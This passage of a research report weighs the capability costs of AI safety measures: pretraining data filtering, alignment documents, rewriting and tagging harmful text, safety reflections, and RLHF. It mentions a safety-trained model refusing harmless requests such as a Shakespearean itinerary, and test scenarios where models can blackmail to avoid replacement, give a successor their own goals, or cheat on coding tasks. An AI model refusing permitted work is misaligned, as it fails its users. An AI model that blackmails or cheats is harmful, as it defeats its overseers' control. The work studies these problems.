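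The type of filter also affects how much post-training a model still needs. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused few ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so a developer using that filter might have to do more post-training to prevent needless refusals. However, small token-filtered models were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, which would make it hard to teach a model to refuse one removed subject and discuss another.

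### Classifier errors

Labeling errors can increase the capability lost to filtering. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier differed from the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. To test the effect of errors, they randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained models on the resulting data. When the classifier was fairly accurate, a small increase in its error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases did progressively less harm.

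A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a very low threshold, but the model loses more capability than it would with a better classifier. The filter then removes nearly all of the unwanted text along with much of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, aggressive filters came closer to the best available trade-off as models grew, but they also lowered performance in all areas.

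Improving the classifier often reduces the capability lost to filtering. When Rathi and Radford made several classifiers remove exactly 20% of tokens, the more accurate ones produced better models. They labelled individual tokens with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are easier to produce, worked almost as well. Token classifiers also learned to correct some mistakes in weak labels, but document classifiers did not.

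Missing labels are a more serious problem. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed labels from half of their training data, and their filter let all the unlabelled text through. The model's *compute ratio*, the inverse of the slowdown factor, was then 0.85 on the subjects they meant to remove, a slowdown of only about 1.2. Real corpora probably have gaps like this, especially in languages with few labelled examples. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the many languages of internet text among the reasons filtering is harder than it looks, along with cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality.

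### Larger models and other subjects

Later experiments have extended these results to larger models. Roland and colleagues, at the research company AE Studio with collaborators at Anthropic, trained language models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their corpus combined web text, code and scientific papers with four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a niche codebase. The four subjects together contained 1% as much text as the rest of the corpus.

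In models with 800 million parameters, filtering left a compute ratio of 0.99 on general text, so making up the loss would take about 1% more compute, or roughly two days of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate. Across the seven sizes, filtered models stayed close to unfiltered ones on general text, but the gap on the removed subjects widened as models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at general language, which it can learn equally well from other text. A larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so it loses more when the text is missing.

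This is the best evidence so far that filtering does little harm to a model's abilities outside the removed subjects. However, the team trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, and measured only how well the models predicted text. It also reported only a single score for the general text, which could hide a loss in a small neighbouring field such as immunology.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in protein models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids as language models learn from words, and biologists use them to predict how mutations affect a protein. The researchers trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. They measured how well each model's predictions agreed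 with laboratory results, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows how much the correlation rose between the smallest and largest models.

| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Larger filtered models got nearly all of the usual improvement on non-viral proteins but only about a third of it on viral ones. At 3 billion parameters, however, the team could be confident of a decline only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and performance barely changed on the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for at most about $80. Proteins are also easier to filter than web text, because public databases already record which ones come from viruses, while developers have to label web text themselves.

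All of these models are small by current standards, and their results may not carry over to the largest ones. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples a filter misses, which would make filtering less effective beyond some size. They also point out that developers label data with models far stronger than the one they are training, which becomes impossible at the frontier. However, filtering could also become more important as models grow. *DETER* (2026), which tests a method that trains a model against medical text during pretraining, suggests that a large model might have enough capacity to retain medical knowledge anyway if ordinary training keeps supplying it.

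Developers of the largest models could settle much of this, but they publish very little. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who report filtering for safety describe their method, the amount of data they remove or the measured effect on capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the documentation released with models often omits the compute spent on filtering. Stella Biderman, who leads the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to filter but keep their pretraining secret, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright concerns.

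### The case against broad filtering

In a 2026 post on X, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided that filtering was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. The post is one of the few public accounts of filtering from a frontier developer. Wei acknowledged that filtering's main attraction is that neither tricking a model nor stealing its weights would reveal something the model never learned.

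According to Wei, removing only text directly about these weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought further research could have improved the broader filtering, but that success would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, leaving models much less useful for science. Wei was unsure whether the reduction in risk would be worth the loss to beneficial research.

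Wei's other concern was that models increasingly use tools to do research, so they can look up what they never learned. Anthropic also tried filtering data that teaches this kind of work, but did not gain enough assurance against misuse. Wei preferred Constitutional Classifiers, the input and output checks described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which developers can update quickly when a new attack appears. Wei still thought filtering might suit subjects with little legitimate use, and topics such as AI control, the study of how to keep an untrusted AI system from doing damage.

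Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but replied that it left out the evidence needed to judge it. Wei had not said how much dangerous knowledge each filter removed or how much related knowledge was lost with it. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a more careful series of classifiers, whether its tests resembled textbook questions or long practical tasks, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

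O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had used to replace the removed documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, replacing the filtered documents with extra text on general biology prevented most of the loss in harmless knowledge. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored close to chance on questions about biological weapons and did not do notably worse on ordinary biology questions. A filter aimed at dangerous biology is likely to remove some ordinary biology too, and the extra text makes up for that loss. An experiment that doesn't replace the removed text would overstate how much capability filtering removes.

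O'Brien also argued that few people need the dangerous knowledge. More than 99% of users might do well with a model whose knowledge of biology stops at about the first year of a doctorate, and a developer could train the removed material back into a separate version for registered scientists. Counting users could understate the loss, however, if those few scientists do some of the most valuable work that models make possible.

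Wei's point about tools has the strongest support. O'Brien and colleagues themselves found that filtered models can use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a web search would supply it too. Filtering may still help. Rathi and Radford argue that a model working from unfamiliar documents must reason about them at length, which gives a classifier more text in which to detect misuse. Filtering and a deployment safeguard could therefore be stronger together than either alone.

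The claim that narrow filtering achieves little is harder to judge. It fits Anthropic's published experiment, where the filtered model kept two-thirds of its above-chance accuracy, but it conflicts with the near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance*. The difference could come from the filters, the replacement text, the size of the models or the tests. A model can fail a multiple-choice test and still help with a practical task, especially if it has tools. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* also notes that the positive results from both teams are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative ones, and calls for more open research. Wei's post includes no figures, so it can't resolve the disagreement.

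Both sides are still predicting how much science a developer would have to give up. Wei said only that effective filtering would likely require removing a very broad range of knowledge. The published experiments that removed whole fields found little damage elsewhere, but by design they counted the loss of legitimate work within those fields as a success. O'Brien's replacement text can protect general biology, but it can't restore knowledge that is useful for both vaccine research and weapons development. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some of this knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. The post calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities.

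The case for filtering is stronger for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can switch off outside classifiers. Developers who keep their weights private can restrict access at deployment instead, though this also limits legitimate science. Anthropic's recent models have tighter safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But the company can lift the restriction for a trusted laboratory without training another model.

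## What it costs to add or rewrite safety data in pretraining

Developers can also make a model safer by adding text to the pretraining corpus instead of removing it. The added text might show AI systems behaving well, explain why harmful material is harmful, or teach the model to refuse. In published experiments, models trained this way scored from about five points below their controls to one point above them on general tests. Adding the text near the end of pretraining seems to lower scores less than spreading it through the whole run. The safety gains are harder to judge because the largest ones appear on tests that closely resemble the added text. When OpenAI tried the method on a stronger model, it found little gain on other tests.

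### How the methods work

Alignment pretraining adds documents in which AI systems face a temptation and act well. Tice and colleagues started from 2,671 of their test scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For each scenario, language models wrote about 2,800 documents that show an AI in a similar position taking the aligned action and explain why it avoided the other one. The documents include news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

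Rewriting keeps the information in harmful text but changes the presentation. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks or history involved. For example, a bare listing for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a scene in which a parent explains the picture to a child. For pages that scored 4 or 5, the model wrote dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. It then turned these dialogues into short educational articles, which the team called moral education data.

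Tagging marks harmful text without rewriting it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special token, meaning that the content may be unsafe, at random positions in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length. The model learns to give this token a higher probability when the surrounding text is harmful. A search procedure called SafeBeam uses those probabilities while the model is answering. It keeps several partial answers at once, drops the half in which the token is most likely to come next, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

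Safety reflections are safety labels inserted into the text at regular intervals. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split each document into segments of up to 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one. They inserted a short note after each segment, either marking it as safe or naming the type of harm, and followed each harm note with the end-of-document token. The trained model labels its own writing in the same way and stops when it labels a passage unsafe.

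### The cost of preparing the text

Language models write or label all of this text, which takes compute. By the same rule of thumb as for scanning a corpus, a writer with *w* parameters that produces a fraction *f* of the corpus adds this share to the cost of pretraining a model with *N* parameters:

$$\frac{wf}{3N}$$

Tice and colleagues used several language models to write the extra documents, and the largest one of known size had 32 billion parameters. If that model had written them all, generating 1% of the corpus for their 6.9-billion-parameter model would have added about 1.5% to the compute. Training on the documents added another 1%, because they came on top of the ordinary corpus. For a model with 300 billion parameters, generating the same share of the corpus with the same writer would add only 0.04%.

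Rewriting takes more compute because it involves far more text. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the model that rewrote the text had 8 billion parameters and produced about 100 billion tokens. Generating those tokens takes 26% as much compute as pretraining their 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, and processing the original pages takes more. They also scored pages with a 7-billion-parameter classifier. If they ran it on the whole corpus, scoring alone took more compute than pretraining.

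Labelling 100 billion tokens for safety reflections takes about 3,200 GPU-hours, even after Li and colleagues made the process at least five times faster. At the training speed that Tice and colleagues report, pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model on that much text would take only about 630 GPU-hours, so labelling would take roughly five times as long as training. For a 300-billion-parameter model, labelling would add about 3% to the GPU-hours needed for training.

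As with scanning, these shares shrink as the trained model grows. Developers can also reuse published text, as later experiments did with both the alignment documents and the rewritten web pages. For a large developer, preparing the data is probably a small part of the tax, and any effect on the model's abilities matters more.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems

Tice and colleagues pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained the treated model on about 5.5 billion tokens of alignment documents. Before any post-training, the untreated model chose the misaligned action in 45% of the test scenarios and the treated model in 9%. On another 1,503 textbook-based scenarios, for which the team wrote no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

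Both models then went through identical post-training. With a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the untreated model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the treated model 9%. Without that prompt, the rates were 35% and 13%. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus helped much less. After post-training, that model still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time when tested without the prompt.

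The treated models did worse on capability tests. The table shows their percentage scores after post-training, with averages recalculated from the individual tests. The final stage added 1 billion tokens after midtraining, half from alignment documents and half from repeated midtraining text. These tokens were about 0.2% of all the training text, although Tice and colleagues describe them as the final 1%.

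| Test | No added documents | Added throughout | Midtraining only | Final stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (facts) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
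| CUTE (handling letters in words) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49.3 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| Loss | – | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Most of the loss comes from a few tests. When the documents were added throughout training, scores on ARC Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points. On PIQA, where guessing gives 50%, that is about two-thirds of the above-chance accuracy. Adding the documents late lowered those two scores less but reduced MMLU by six points, a fifth of its above-chance accuracy.

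Tice and colleagues call this tax minimal, but losing a few points can be equivalent to losing a lot of compute. If the seven tests together behave like one benchmark with α = 1 on Ho and colleagues' scale, a fall from 49.3% to 44.7% corresponds to a threefold slowdown, or about seven months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold yearly rate. A fall to 47.4% corresponds to a slowdown by a factor of 1.6, or about three months. If scores on these tests rise twice as steeply with capability, the slowdowns shrink to factors of 1.7 and 1.2. Even these smaller slowdowns would matter to a company in close competition.

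Each condition was run only once, so some of the loss may be due to chance. Other models from the same experiment give a rough check. When the team added the same documents to the corpus that lacked AI discussion, the average score fell by 1.1 points with documents added throughout training and by 0.1 with documents added in the final stage, but rose by 0.6 with documents added only in midtraining. The affected tests also changed. With documents added throughout, ARC Easy and PIQA held steady, while GSM8K dropped from 35% to 24%. Adding documents late lowered MMLU by one point instead of six. Because the two versions of the experiment gave such different results, the true loss could be close to zero or several points.

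Much of the loss may also have little to do with alignment. The team trained another set of models on documents about AI systems behaving badly. These models lost 3.3 points when the documents were added throughout training, 1.4 when they were added only in midtraining, and 0.4 when they were added in the final stage. Each of the first two losses is about 70% of the corresponding loss from the alignment documents. One possible reason is that the makers of the web corpus had tuned it to raise scores on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding almost anything else could lower them. If so, a developer might reduce the loss by improving the quality and variety of the synthetic text, without changing its message.

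### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

Maini and colleagues trained a model on the untreated corpus for comparison and found almost no loss of capability. After pretraining, all their models received the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, after which almost none complied with harmful requests. Differences between the models appeared when the team fine-tuned them on GSM8K, ordinary mathematics training that can weaken refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after that step. From the second row on, each row adds to the one before.

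| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeed | Average on nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated corpus | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| With moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly less safe, which suggests that some exposure to harmful material can help later safety training. The complete mixture nearly halved the success rate, and the average capability score was 0.1 points higher than the control's.

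Some of the individual scores behind that average fell and others rose. Scores fell from 7.0% to 4.7% on GSM8K and from 35.2% to 33.3% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. They rose by about three points on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Two of the nine tests could hardly have detected a loss because the untreated model already scored close to chance, with 18.8% on CommonsenseQA (chance is 20%) and 27.4% on MMLU (chance is 25%).

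The rewritten text may also have taught the model things unrelated to safety. The model that rewrote it was more than four times the size of the model being trained, and a small model can learn a good deal from clear text written by a larger one. This gain could hide a loss of capability caused by the safety content. A stricter control would train on the same amount of ordinary text, rewritten by the same larger model without a safety message.

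Tagging lowered the success rate further, to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the team introduced the tags only during instruction tuning. However, the capability table has no row for the tagged model. Tagging also relies on SafeBeam, which needs roughly ten times as much computation per answer as ordinary sampling when it keeps ten partial answers going. In Leike's unit of extra inference compute, that is a tax of about 900%. A developer would have to find a way to use the tags with much less computation before offering such a model to millions of people.

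The evidence on needless refusals is mixed. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, though their introduction mentions a modest one. Li and colleagues tested the released model, SafeLM, on everyday requests and rated 89% of its answers as helpful, compared with 94% for their own control. SafeLM declined to write a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and an advertisement for diapers. It scored 13% on IFEval, compared with 27% for the control. The two models had different post-training, so the gap can't be attributed to pretraining alone, but general knowledge tests would not have shown it.

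### Adding the text early or late

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding alignment documents late reduced misaligned choices the most before post-training. The rate was 9% when documents were added throughout, 6% when they were added only in midtraining and 1% when they were added only in the final stage. After post-training without a system prompt, adding documents throughout gave the lowest rate, at 13.2%, compared with 15.2% for the final stage only and 24.2% for midtraining only. Adding documents only in the final stage therefore kept most of the benefit with about a tenth as many alignment documents.

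With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, the model with documents added throughout and the one with documents added only in the final stage were almost equally safe, at 9.3% and 9.4%. The first lost 4.6 points of capability and the second lost 1.9, less than half as much.

The late models started from the same pretraining checkpoint as the untreated model, while the model with documents added throughout came from a separate run. If the shared run happened to turn out well, the late models would have benefited from that too. Still, adding documents throughout gave the lowest average in all three sets of models: those with alignment documents on the ordinary corpus, those with alignment documents on the filtered corpus, and those with documents about misaligned AI. This is stronger evidence for an advantage of late insertion than a single pair of runs would be.

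It is less clear why midtraining did worse than the final stage, which used the same half-billion tokens of documents. The reason may be that the documents made up only 1% of the text in midtraining but half of it in the final stage. Tice and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they acknowledge that they have no clear explanation for several of their results on timing.

Inserting the documents late also makes experiments much cheaper. At the team's rate of $1.75 per GPU-hour, training one of its models from scratch cost about $35,000. The final stage covers about 1/550 as much text, so it would cost less than $100, excluding post-training and testing. A developer could try many sets of documents on one pretrained model and drop the idea without losing the main run.

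In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to introduce the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding the safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, they trained the models only on the safest text. The models averaged 37.2%, 36.7% and 35.6%, respectively, on seven capability tests, so those given the safety data earlier scored slightly higher. A fourth model, trained only on the safest text throughout, averaged 36.1%.

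None of these four models trained on the untreated corpus, so the results can show whether one start time reduces capability more than another, but not how much each reduces it compared with no treatment. The untreated control from Maini and colleagues can't fill this gap because the two teams' scores are not comparable. Maini and colleagues' model with rewritten pages, refusals and moral education scored 33.3% on TriviaQA, while Sam and colleagues' version of nearly the same recipe scored 12.7%.

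TriviaQA also accounts for more than half of the difference between starting at 0% and at 60%. Without it, the averages are 41.3%, 41.2% and 40.5%, a spread of less than one point. Sam and colleagues attribute the advantage of an early start to the quality of the synthetic text. The models that started earlier were trained on more of that text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of timing and quantity.

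The best start time for safety depended on how the model would be used. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% of pretraining produced the safest models both before and after instruction tuning, while starting at around 20% was best after fine-tuning on mathematics. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was safest, perhaps because the model then had the most time to learn what the marker meant. Early starts slightly reduced needless refusals under ordinary sampling but slightly increased them under SafeBeam.

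"Late" means different things in the two experiments. A model that starts 60% of the way through pretraining still has 240 billion tokens left, far more than the midtraining and final stages of the alignment experiment combined. Sam and colleagues' result suggests that developers can wait until partway through pretraining, but it does not show that rewriting would work in a brief final stage.

### Training a model to check its own writing

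Li and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with and without safety reflections. With reflections, the average score on six knowledge and common-sense tests fell from 47.6% to 46.8%. Instruction-following improved slightly, and the share of helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 94% to 96%. The control had ordinary safety post-training, while the treated model had reflections in both pretraining and post-training, so the 0.8-point drop is the combined effect of the changes to both stages.

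The team also measured how much each stage contributed. In one attack, someone writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The table shows how often the model then complied.

| Where the team added reflections | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 7.5% |

Reflections in pretraining did not help against this attack unless the model was trained on them again in post-training. Post-training alone achieved about four-fifths of the total reduction. Adding the pretraining part more than halved what remained, but it required nearly all of the labelling. A developer with a target of 20% could skip the pretraining part, but one with a target of 10% would need both.

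Reflections also add overhead when the model is used, because it writes one after about every hundred words. If 100 words take about 130 tokens and a reflection takes four, answers become about 3% longer, which is far less overhead than SafeBeam adds.

In a variation on the method, a 20-billion-parameter model added a short hint to each reflection about how the next passage follows from the last. The average capability score rose to 48.8%, 1.2 points above the control. As with the rewritten web pages, part of the gain may come from learning from a larger model.

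Li and colleagues compared reflections with filtering and rewriting by training small models on the effects of invented drugs. The models were meant to answer questions about side effects but refuse to say which drug would cause a given harm. When the forbidden statements were rewritten as warnings, the model still answered 43% of forbidden questions under attack. Filtering out every mention of harmful effects prevented nearly all successful attacks, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. The model trained with reflections answered 7.6% of forbidden questions and kept 75% accuracy on legitimate ones. The experiment shows how a model can infer something dangerous from harmless facts, though real medical knowledge is much less orderly.

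The benefit lasts only while the developer controls the model. In the main fine-tuning tests, the developer mixed a few safety examples into the customer's training data and prompted the model to begin with a reflection. Without those two protections, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 21% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 80% after hostile fine-tuning. Reflections are therefore a poor choice for an open-weight model.

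Models with reflections in both pretraining and post-training were the safest at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but models with reflections only in post-training quickly became better at recognising unsafe text as they grew. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models might need reflections in only the later part of pretraining, which would reduce the labelling cost.

### Whether the safety gains last

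The effect of the alignment documents lasted when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, with rates of misaligned choices barely changing. But the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in general. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, models gave extreme answers to unrelated questions whether or not they had been trained on the alignment documents.

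The type of document also mattered a great deal. Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, and stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Neither worked nearly as well as the documents based on the test scenarios, which the team says may be mainly because those documents closely match the test. The effect extended to the held-out textbook scenarios, but those questions have the same format and cover similar dilemmas.

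Better ordinary training can produce similar scores. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, pretrained on more than ten times as much text, chose the misaligned action in 15.2% of the scenarios without a system prompt, the same rate as the model with documents added in the final stage. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, Olmo 2 chose it in 7.7%, compared with 9.3% for the model with documents added throughout. Both Olmo models averaged more than 60% on the capability tests. The documents may have made up for weaknesses that a stronger model would not have had.

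OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is the most serious evidence against the method. The researchers started with a model that had been through ordinary pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents and a second on the same amount of text about misaligned AI. A third copy received neither. They then trained all three to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other questions, with no safety training.

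The three models did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, or on competitive programming. This rules out a large loss of capability but possibly not a loss of a point or two, since the post gives no scores. The comparison also covers only abilities that the models practised heavily during reasoning training, which might have repaired earlier damage.

On the original scenarios, the model trained on alignment documents did best and the one trained on misalignment documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between models were smaller than in the earlier experiment, partly because all three chose the aligned action much more often. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook scenarios.

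The pattern did not hold on more realistic tests. OpenAI ran seven sets of conversational tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception and one in which a model facing replacement can blackmail someone. The two copies with extra documents scored at least as well as the copy without them on all seven, but differed clearly from each other on only two. The copy with alignment documents did better on blackmail, and the copy with misalignment documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. If documents about good and bad behaviour help about equally, it may matter more that they discuss AI safety than which kind of behaviour they show.

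In the agentic tests, the models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems. The three models scored about the same on average. On both the conversational and agentic tests, further reinforcement learning changed behaviour more than the documents had.

OpenAI describes these results as preliminary and lists several limits. The researchers tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. They added the documents in midtraining, which they considered easier to test and therefore more likely to be adopted, but the effects of earlier exposure might last longer. They also did not check whether the documents merely taught the model to recognise tests. Leaving out safety training made the documents' effect easier to see, but a real product would include that training, which might strengthen or erase the effect.

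The small quantity of text is not a complete explanation, because Tice and colleagues needed only 500 million tokens in the final stage to get most of their effect, although in a much more lightly trained model. Their experiment was limited to single questions with two possible answers and used no reinforcement learning. The safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the scenarios dealt with deception and power-seeking, so more relevant post-training might have closed much of the gap without any special pretraining. OpenAI's experiment is more relevant to a company building reasoning agents.

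### The price of a measure that may not last

A measure with a small capability loss is efficient only if it also improves safety. On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the final stage lowered misaligned choices by about 20 points, with a capability loss of 1.9. On OpenAI's agentic tests, training on similar documents produced no measurable improvement on average. For a developer targeting agentic behaviour, the capability loss per unit of safety gained may therefore be undefined, however small the loss.

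If the effect of safety documents added in pretraining doesn't last, they only add their own slowdown to that of post-training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding the documents has a slowdown factor of 1.02 and that reaching the target through post-training alone has a factor of 1.20. If the documents reduce the post-training factor to 1.10, the total is 1.12. If they make no difference to post-training, the total is 1.22.

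When the early tax is this small, a developer might reasonably add the documents without being sure they work. With these numbers, the documents reduce the average delay if they have at least a 23% chance of working. But if their true slowdown is 1.25, which the capability results do not rule out, they would cause more delay than post-training alone, even if they removed the need for it. To know which case applies, a developer would need to measure the early tax with repeated runs and test how much post-training the documents replace. OpenAI's experiment, like the earlier one, did not include the second test, because its models had no safety training.

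## What fine-tuning and RLHF cost

Safety training after pretraining takes little compute, but it can weaken abilities the model already had, by an amount that depends heavily on the method. In published experiments, training on a thousand crude refusal examples halved a reasoning model's test scores, while a more careful method lowered scores by about two points. Ordinary post-training often raises large models' overall scores, though they lose some factual knowledge. Safety-trained models also refuse some harmless requests and answer others less fully, which users notice quickly but general benchmarks don't measure.

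### Why later training erodes earlier abilities

The same weights in a language model contribute to arithmetic, translation and refusals, so an update that improves one of these skills can make the model worse at the others. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*.

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to conflicting gradients, as in the earlier formula for a single training step. A safety step changes the loss on a general ability by about −η⟨*g*_safe, *g*_ref⟩, where *g*_safe and *g*_ref are the gradients of the safety loss and the loss on that ability.

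A hypothetical model has two weights, with *g*_safe = (1, −2), *g*_ref = (1, 1) and a learning rate η of 0.1. The safety step changes the weights by (−0.1, +0.2), which lowers the safety loss by 0.5 and raises the general loss by 0.1. One such step does little harm, but safety training takes many steps, often with no general text to offset the changes.

Interference between gradients is one cause of the tax. Sun and colleagues also mention badly calibrated refusals and objectives that don't capture what the developer wants. A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge but fail to use it, as Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes evidence from some models that post-training changes refusals more readily than it changes underlying knowledge and reasoning.

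### Keeping the model close to its starting point

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from where it started. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over answers *y* that the new model writes. Here π(*y*) and π₀(*y*) are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the answer. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the total reward as

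$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where *r*_PM is the score from a model of human preferences and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used a λ of 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1. On their scale, a difference of 0.1 between two answers means that a person would prefer the better one only 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues thought so weak a penalty might be unnecessary.

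KL divergence seems to predict forgetting. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), forgetting depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point on the new task, regardless of the training algorithm. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across the paper's experiments, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Models forgot less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself, so training mostly shifts probability among things it might already have said. Supervised fine-tuning pushes it towards someone else's text, which can be much further from what it would have said. The researchers don't know why a larger divergence does more damage, and they haven't tested the relationship on frontier models.

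Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If forgetting is proportional to the divergence, doubling the gain in reward would quadruple the forgetting, and the last improvements in safety would cause the most forgetting. The two findings come from different models and tasks, so this is only a rough guide.

### Early measurements

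OpenAI reported an alignment tax in InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that RLHF made the model worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, at translating French into English and at HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. Their remedy was to mix pretraining text into RLHF. The model then maximised

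$$\mathbb{E}\left[r - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\ln \pi(x)\right]$$

The first term is the reward *r* minus a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised fine-tuned model π_SFT, where training starts. The second term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text *x*, and γ sets the weight of this term.

Mixing in pretraining text reduced the drops in performance on every test and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, with little effect on how much people liked its answers. The model still trailed GPT-3 in translation and on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores, probably because it discourages useful changes along with harmful ones.

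Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the tax depended on model size. They applied RLHF to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models suffered "severe 'alignment taxes'", while the 13-billion-parameter and 52-billion-parameter models improved on questions posed without worked examples, except on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. The small models may have been at an unfair disadvantage, since nearly all the preference data came from conversations with the 52-billion-parameter models.

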